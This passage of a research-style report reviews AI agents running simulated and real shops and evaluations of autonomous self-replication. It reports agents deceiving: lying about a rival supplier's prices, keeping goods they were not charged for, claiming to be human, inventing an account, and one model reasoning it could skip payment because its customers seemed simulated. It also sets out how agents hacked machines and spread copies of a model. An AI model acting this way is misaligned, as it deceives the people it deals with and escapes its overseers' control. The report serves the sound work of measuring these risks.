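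The correlation is unreliable, however. With nine models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. The low figure also depends on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 although its memory did not fill until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. That doesn't show that full memories cause breakdowns either, because an agent that takes few actions per day will fill its memory and break down on later days.

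Breakdowns don't require a full memory, since Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling, on average, before their memories filled. The agents' input also wasn't too long for the models, which accept at least 100,000 tokens. In most runs, the scaffold never gave them more than 30,000 at once. GPT-4o mini did worse when the researchers gave it more memory.

So memory overflow isn't the general cause of these breakdowns, and a longer memory wouldn't reliably prevent them. Lost information could still have contributed to some, since seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memories had filled, three of them within six days.

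### A year of trading with dishonest suppliers

A newer version of the test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, starts the agent with $500 and runs for a simulated year. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after agreeing to them. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders than in the first version. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. Unsold stock doesn't count, so an agent can no longer score well by stockpiling.

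The scores below combine the leaderboard with the latest results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from 24 September:

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |

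Progress has been fast but uneven. Grok 4.3 ended the year with $35, and Grok 4.7 with more than $10,000. But Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Opus 4.8 made less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as better aligned than Opus 4.7 but worse at the benchmark. According to a post that Backlist reproduces, the Opus 4.8 system card lists weak robustness against adversarial agents as one reason for the worse performance.

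An agent can lose money by trusting too easily, even if it forgets nothing. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before it had the order details, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. The model also paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks.

Some of the agents were also dishonest. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous supplier's prices were about a fifth lower than they really were. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Such tactics can raise a score, but they aren't necessary for a good one. GPT-6 Astra has the highest balance, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied.

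Nobody knows how well a skilled person would do at this version of the test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 a year. This is a projection, not a human baseline like the one in the first Vending-Bench. It implies an average gain of about $171 a day, including the weeks spent finding suppliers and learning what sells. If the estimate is right, GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of what was possible, but if good play would yield only $30,000, it earned about half. The estimate suggests plenty of room for improvement, but we wouldn't put much weight on the exact fraction.

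### An online shop with a human comparison

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison with people. Its agents ran a simulated online shop for 365 days, choosing from 98,843 real products on 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. Each shop started with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and could list up to 50 products. The shop held no stock, so when a customer ordered a product, it bought that product from a supplier at once. It received the customer's money only days later, so an agent could run short of cash because it was selling well. Refunds and bad reviews also came late, so the agent had to work out which earlier decision had caused them.

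The team tested eight models three times with each of two scaffolds, making 48 runs. The first scaffold, ReAct, offered little beyond the 26 shop tools. The second, Hermes, added tools for writing code, planning and keeping long-term notes. Three people with no experience of selling online also each spent five days running a shop. The team also wrote a simple program that removed products with no recent sales or with supply problems, and replaced them with others picked using keywords in the daily market report.

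| Who ran the shop | Final net assets (yuan) | Orders | Profit margin | Activity in the least active 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 46.9% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 51.3% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | 35,560 | 1,808 | 39.9% | 31.7% |
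| Simple program | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40.3% | 100% |

The last column covers the agent's least active 30-day period and shows the share of its twice-daily turns in which it used at least one shop tool.

The best combination of model and scaffold, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, ended with 27.3% of the human average. That result is uncertain because its three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55% of their average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average across the two scaffolds. Six of the 16 combinations did worse than the simple program.

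The gap looks smaller when measured in doublings. The people multiplied their starting funds by about 73, or 6.2 doublings, and Qwen3.7-Max by about 20, or 4.3 doublings. A modest advantage in growth rate can compound into a large difference over a year. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the people used a dashboard and the agents used text-based tools.

### Forgetting, drift and poor judgement

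Shi and colleagues suggest two likely reasons for the gap, though they did not measure how much each contributed. Some agents gradually stopped managing the shop or following up on earlier decisions. Others stayed active but lost sight of the goal of ending with as much money as possible, or kept to policies that were not working.

Three kinds of failure may need different fixes. An agent forgets when it loses or misstates a fact it once had. It drifts when it stops working towards its goal, even though it could still act. It shows poor commercial judgement when it has the facts and pursues the goal but makes bad business decisions. Better notes should help with forgetting. A timely reminder might help with drift, although Sonnet ignored dozens of reminders in the vending machine test. Neither would do much for poor judgement, such as failing to recognise a good product.

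On day 282 of a MerchantBench run, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly recalled that the simulation would end on day 285. It stopped filling empty places in its shop, although 83 days remained, and corrected the mistake only after day 285 had passed.

Drift was more common. With ReAct, the same model mostly stopped searching for new products and increasingly just responded to supplier problems. Supply-chain checks grew from 14% to 34% of its tool calls as its total activity fell. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover. It used no shop tool in 355 of its remaining 523 turns, although it could still have made money.

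Better memory can also do harm by preserving an agent's mistakes. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones. This was false, because demand for each product in the simulation was independent of the others. The agent kept the rule in its notes and went on removing products, cutting its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. A later summary of its notes would probably have preserved the mistake too.

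GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct is the best evidence that judgement is a separate problem. It used a shop tool in nearly every turn, even in its least active month, and kept all 50 places in the shop filled. It made more than 7,000 tool calls, close to the people's 8,300, but finished with 19% of their net assets. Its profit margin was higher than theirs, but it received about a tenth as many orders. The people moved to more expensive products as they built up cash and returned to cheaper ones if that failed. They also changed their range to suit the season, and by winter they were mostly selling products in the top fifth of the catalogue for demand.

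*CEO-Bench* (2026) tested whether long runs explain why agents lose money managing a simulated company. Runs normally last 500 simulated days. When the researchers shortened them to 50 days and told the agents to finish with as much cash as possible, every model they tested still ended with less than it started with, so forgetting events from a year earlier cannot explain those losses. Fifty days may be too short for some investments to pay off, but the agents knew the deadline and could have planned for it.

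Scaffolds affect all three failures, sometimes for the worse. In MerchantBench, agents with Hermes ended with 53% more on average than agents with ReAct, and seven of the eight models improved. In *CEO-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in their makers' own coding scaffolds than in a minimal one because they took far fewer actions per simulated day. A scaffold made for finishing coding tasks may lead an agent to stop while a business still needs attention.

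### Anthropic's real shop

Real customers make some of these weaknesses more expensive. In early 2025, in an experiment named Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Willison's *Project Vend* lists the agent's tools, which included notes, web search and a way to talk to customers over Slack, the office messaging system. Its instructions were to make a profit and not to let its balance fall below zero.

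The AI shopkeeper lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees talked it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. It also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* adds that it repeatedly set the wrong prices and made up an account on the payment service Venmo. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, though.

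Most of the losses seem to have come from poor judgement. Selling a metal cube for less than it cost is a bad decision whether or not the agent remembers the previous month. The episode with the blazer is closer to drift, and the invented account is a kind of fabrication that agents also produce in shorter tasks. Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius, but thought most of the failures had clear fixes, some through changes to the set-up and others through more capable models.

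In the second phase, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. AllMind's *Project Vend* lists the other changes, which included customer records, a better view of the stock, improved web search and a second agent acting as chief executive. Anthropic also set up machines in New York and London. It reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the phase went on.

That is real progress, but we can't tell how much of it came from the models. Anthropic changed the set-up throughout and never ran the old model with the new tools or the new model with the old tools. Some of the changes also help only with specific mistakes that somebody has already noticed. For example, an agent that can see what it paid for an item is less likely to sell it at a loss.

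The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that manipulation and legal problems remained. Its summary of the second phase describes agents without strict guidelines as often too friendly and lacking business sense. This is a plausible result of training models to be helpful to whoever is talking to them.

A trial at the Wall Street Journal that December went much worse. Two Claude agents ran a kiosk in the newspaper's office with $1,000, one as shopkeeper and the other as chief executive. They ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and Futurism reports that these purchases ruined the business. Putting a second agent in charge did not prevent them, and an approach that had made a profit in one office failed in another.

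### What newer agents do better

The collapses of early 2025 have become much rarer among leading models, at least with vending machines. Andon Labs finds that the top models on Vending-Bench 2 keep using their tools at a steady rate for the whole year, whereas every model slowed down in the first version. The second version's better reminders and clearer scoring may explain part of the change, but they can't explain why some models still do badly on it while others earn thousands of dollars with the same tools.

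This is good evidence that drift is decreasing, but it hasn't disappeared. Most of the models in MerchantBench, all from 2026, became less active over the year, and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed almost fully active with one scaffold but not the other. Outside business tests, current models can still drift after a setback. In a 141-hour run of Minecraft, GPT-6 Astra lost all its equipment in an explosion and then did little but farm potatoes for several hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

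We have less evidence about forgetting. Andon Labs remarked in September 2026 that models misremember prices all the time. It counts a false price as a lie only if the correct figure was still in the model's record or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. The remark suggests that forgetting is still common, but that it now leads to a slightly worse deal rather than the failure of the agent's business. We can't say whether these errors are becoming less frequent without counts for successive models.

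Commercial judgement has clearly improved in some respects. Andon Labs links high scores to finding good suppliers and negotiating persistently, so the rising balances probably reflect better buying as well as steadier work. The largest gap is still in judgement, however. GPT-5.6 Sol earned over $9,000 on Vending-Bench 2, but in MerchantBench, where an agent must choose among nearly 100,000 products as demand changes, it earned less than a quarter of what beginners did, even with the better scaffold. MerchantBench did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

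Future tests could separate these failures more clearly. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), another year-long simulation of an online shop, scores negotiation, fraud avoidance, cash flow and long-term learning separately from final profit. An evaluator could also pause an agent halfway through the year and give it a correct summary of the business. If its results then recovered, it had probably forgotten something. If they didn't, the evaluator could give the same shop to a fresh copy of the model. A better result from the copy would suggest that the first agent had drifted.

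### How much profit an agent needs

An agent can support itself if it earns more than it costs to run, even if it trades less well than a person. On Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Sol made about $13,900 over the year and cost $104 in model usage, while GPT-6 Astra made about $15,000 and cost $810. If real businesses were like this one, both models could pay for themselves many times over. Grok 4.3 could not, since it ended the year with only $35 of its original $500.

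Running a real business is harder than running the simulated one, where Andon Labs gives the agent a machine, a location and a bank account that never closes. GPT-6 Sol's $104 is what OpenAI charges for using a model on shared hardware, but a copy running by itself would have to rent whole machines, which could cost far more. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records that its seven real vending machines had taken in just over $14,000 in total, before costs, with people restocking them for a fee.

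Agents may also behave differently when they suspect that their customers aren't real. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs showed a passage in which Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were part of a simulation. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where the agents have advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and hired staff. Published accounts from businesses like these that include the cost of the model and human help would be much better evidence than simulations of whether an agent can support itself.

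## Getting a server compared with keeping a copy running

An agent that earns enough to rent a server still has to install a copy of its model there and keep that copy running. In 2025 the leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at these later stages. If conditions are easy, some agents can now start a working copy in most attempts, but there is very little evidence about how long such a copy would last.

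### RepliBench by date and stage

According to AISI, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time on the same 11.

The average combines stages with very different results. In AISI's breakdown for the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at replicating onto that computing power and keeping access to it.

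Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early stages and 30% of the time at each of two later ones. Its average success rate per stage is 60%, but if the stages are independent, it completes all four in only about 7% of attempts. Perfecting both early stages would raise this to 9%, while improving both later stages to 60% would raise it to 29%.

The tasks are also simplified, and AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a model with a perfect score might be unable to replicate itself, and might not try to unless asked.

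Simplifying the tasks may also have inflated the early scores more than the later ones. A simplified identity check is probably easier to pass than a real one, whereas installing a model on a test server is much the same as installing it on a rented one. So for an agent with no accounts of its own, getting the server could still be the harder part.

These appear to be the latest RepliBench scores AISI has published, and they leave out a year of new models. They may also have understated what models could do at the time. AISI says it may generally underestimate models' abilities, and it raised one model's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks by nearly ten percentage points just by improving the scaffold. The scores are therefore better evidence of which stages were harder in 2025 than of what agents can do now.

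### Why the later stages are harder

Later stages have more requirements. An order for a server succeeds if the provider accepts it, but a working copy needs complete model files, enough memory, compatible software and a scaffold that can reach the model. If any of these is missing, the copy will not work. A failure may also result from a mistake at an earlier stage. For example, an agent that rents a server with too little memory passes the test of obtaining computing power, then fails to install the model because no installation could work on that server.

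Feedback also takes longer. A provider often confirms or rejects an order within moments, but a large model can spend several minutes loading before it fails. Some faults appear only after days or weeks, when the server restarts for maintenance, the disk fills up or a bill falls due. By then the agent may have reported success and moved on. In METR's pilot, for example, the faults in Claude-assistant's restart script would have mattered only once the scaffold stopped.

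Keeping a copy running is also harder because the task never ends. If a copy has a 1% chance each day of a fault it can't repair, it has a 74% chance of lasting 30 days but less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. To have a 90% chance of lasting a year, it would need to cut the daily risk to about 0.03%.

A replicating agent may not need copies that last so long. With a daily risk of 1%, a copy lasts 100 days on average. If it makes a new copy every 50 days, it makes about 1.5 on average before it fails, so the number of copies grows. This assumes that copies fail independently. If they all share a software bug or a payment account, one fault could stop them all at once.

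AISI did not test these explanations, and a simpler one is that it may have set harder tasks for the later stages. Something similar happened in one of its multi-step cybersecurity tests, where models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three steps but rarely the other two. AISI scored each step in isolation, so the difficulty of chaining steps can't explain the gap. Timing skilled people on the RepliBench tasks would show whether agents do worse at later stages even when the tasks take people equally long.

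### What three experiments supplied

RepliBench scores its tasks separately, but three other experiments tested whether agents could complete a longer sequence of steps in one run. In a Fudan University study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. Air and colleagues found that the success rate in the Palisade experiment rose from 6% to 81% in about a year. In an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman found that small models could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when combining them.

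In each case, the experimenters supplied things that a real agent would have to obtain:

| Experiment | Main result | What the experimenters supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 11 of 32 systems produced a working copy | A machine that the agent could access, with basic software; model files stored locally |
| Air and colleagues | 6% with Claude Opus 4, 81% with Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakly defended machines with suitable hardware; instructions on which ones to target; an open model for closed models to install |
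| Zhou and Freeman | Small models failed to combine the steps reliably; GLM-5.2, a stronger open model, completed the sequence | An isolated network with some security steps removed; a separate server to run GLM-5.2 |

None of the agents had to earn money, rent a machine or keep up the payments on one.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the Fudan study as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously, and the original RepliBench results as weak evidence that they can't. The two conflict less than these ratings suggest, because RepliBench covers many separate tasks and the Fudan study a few longer ones. According to the review, neither shows sustained replication despite realistic obstacles, such as the need to acquire resources and avoid detection.

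### One success in ten trials

Pan and colleagues gave each system ten trials. A trial succeeded if the copied model and its scaffold were both running and answered queries. Success rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

With ten trials each, these rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.3% to 45% for the smaller model and 35% to 93% for the larger one. A system seems to have needed only one success to count among the 11. A system that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten trials, so some of the other 21 may have had the ability too.

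The study is good evidence that some open models could install themselves on a prepared machine in early 2025. It is much weaker evidence about whether a copy would keep running, because one that answers queries at the end of a trial may still fail at the next restart.

### Where Palisade's runs broke down

Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got, and the models failed at different points. The published percentages imply some of the totals below:

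| Model | Runs without a refusal | Found the model files | Started a copy | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 35 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 26 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 12 | 12 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target machine in all 37 runs that it didn't refuse, but only six of them ended with a working copy. It started a copy in 26 runs, and in 20 of them the copy never responded. An agent that took the started program as proof of success would have been wrong in most of those 26 runs.

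Unlike Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 usually failed before starting a copy, but every copy it started worked. So the agents do not all fail at the same late stage, and fixing Opus 4.5's main weakness would not have helped GPT-5.4.

Claude Opus 4.5 took control of the machine every time but completed the whole task in only 16% of attempts. The next model, Opus 4.6, succeeded in 81%, and that improvement could only have come from the later stages. This is a strong reason not to treat AISI's 2025 pattern as a lasting limit, at least for getting a copy started.

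Some agents copied a different model rather than themselves. Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model because they can't access their own weights, as The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* explains. Agents built on Qwen did copy their own weights. In one run, an agent using Qwen 3.6 spread through machines in four countries, and each copy attacked the next machine. This is better evidence of a working copy than an answer to a test query, because the copy had to repeat the whole process.

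Palisade also built a simulator that chains the measured results together. For Opus, it produced 13,000 simulated copies in twelve hours, with the number doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets. A chain started by Opus would also slow down after the first step if Opus could install only Qwen, because the best Qwen model succeeded in just 33% of attempts.

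Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about uncontrolled AI acting on its own. The experiment is more informative about criminal use, because a criminal could supply much of what Palisade supplied, including model files, hardware and a list of targets, whereas an unaided agent would have to find them.

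### Small models and cheap devices

Zhou and Freeman studied whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices instead of data centres. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. But models with 30 billion parameters or fewer made mistakes when they had to combine the steps.

GLM-5.2 did much better, setting up a test system on all eight machines of an isolated virtual network in four of five attempts, according to The Geek's *Anthropic использовала подход Яндекса для изучения угроз распространения ИИ*, a report in Russian. With only five attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 28% to over 99%. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that the researchers had removed some security steps.

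GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that critics say the experiments therefore do not show self-replication. On a strict definition they are right, because GLM-5.2 did not copy itself onto the machines it reached. The replicator that Zhou and Freeman warn about would have to be small enough to run on cheap devices and capable enough to complete the whole sequence. In their experiments, small models met the first condition and GLM-5.2 met the second.

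Even a model that met both conditions would spread slowly. The 15 television boxes in the study, which cost about $55 each, together produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day. A run that needed 100,000 tokens would take about three days, consistent with Zhou and Freeman's estimate that such a replicator would take days to double. Splitting a model across devices also makes it depend on more machines. If the model needed all 15 boxes and each were available 99% of the time, the model would be available only 86% of the time.

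Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 makes a rapid change plausible. But the projection is based on simplified tests, so a small model could match GLM-5.2 in those tests and still fail against devices with their normal security.

Small models' trouble with the full sequence is consistent with the Fudan study, in which a model with 14 billion parameters copied itself. That model succeeded in only one trial in ten, on a machine prepared for the purpose, whereas Anthropic's agents had to deal with a network of devices. A claim that models of a certain size can replicate means little without the success rate and a list of what the experimenters supplied.

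### How long a copy lasts

The main results of all three experiments record whether agents got a copy or a test system running, not how long it kept running. RepliBench includes persistence tasks, but AISI's published scores for them are a year old. The rapid progress at starting copies may not extend to keeping them running, because an agent can check within minutes whether a copy responds, but a fault that would stop it may take weeks to appear.

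An evaluator could measure persistence by leaving a copy on an isolated server for a month and introducing ordinary faults at random, such as a restart, a full disk or an expired password. The score would be the time until the copy stopped working for good. The evaluator should run the same test on a second copy maintained only by a standard program that restarts it after a crash. If the first copy lasted no longer than the second, the agent's own maintenance would have added nothing.
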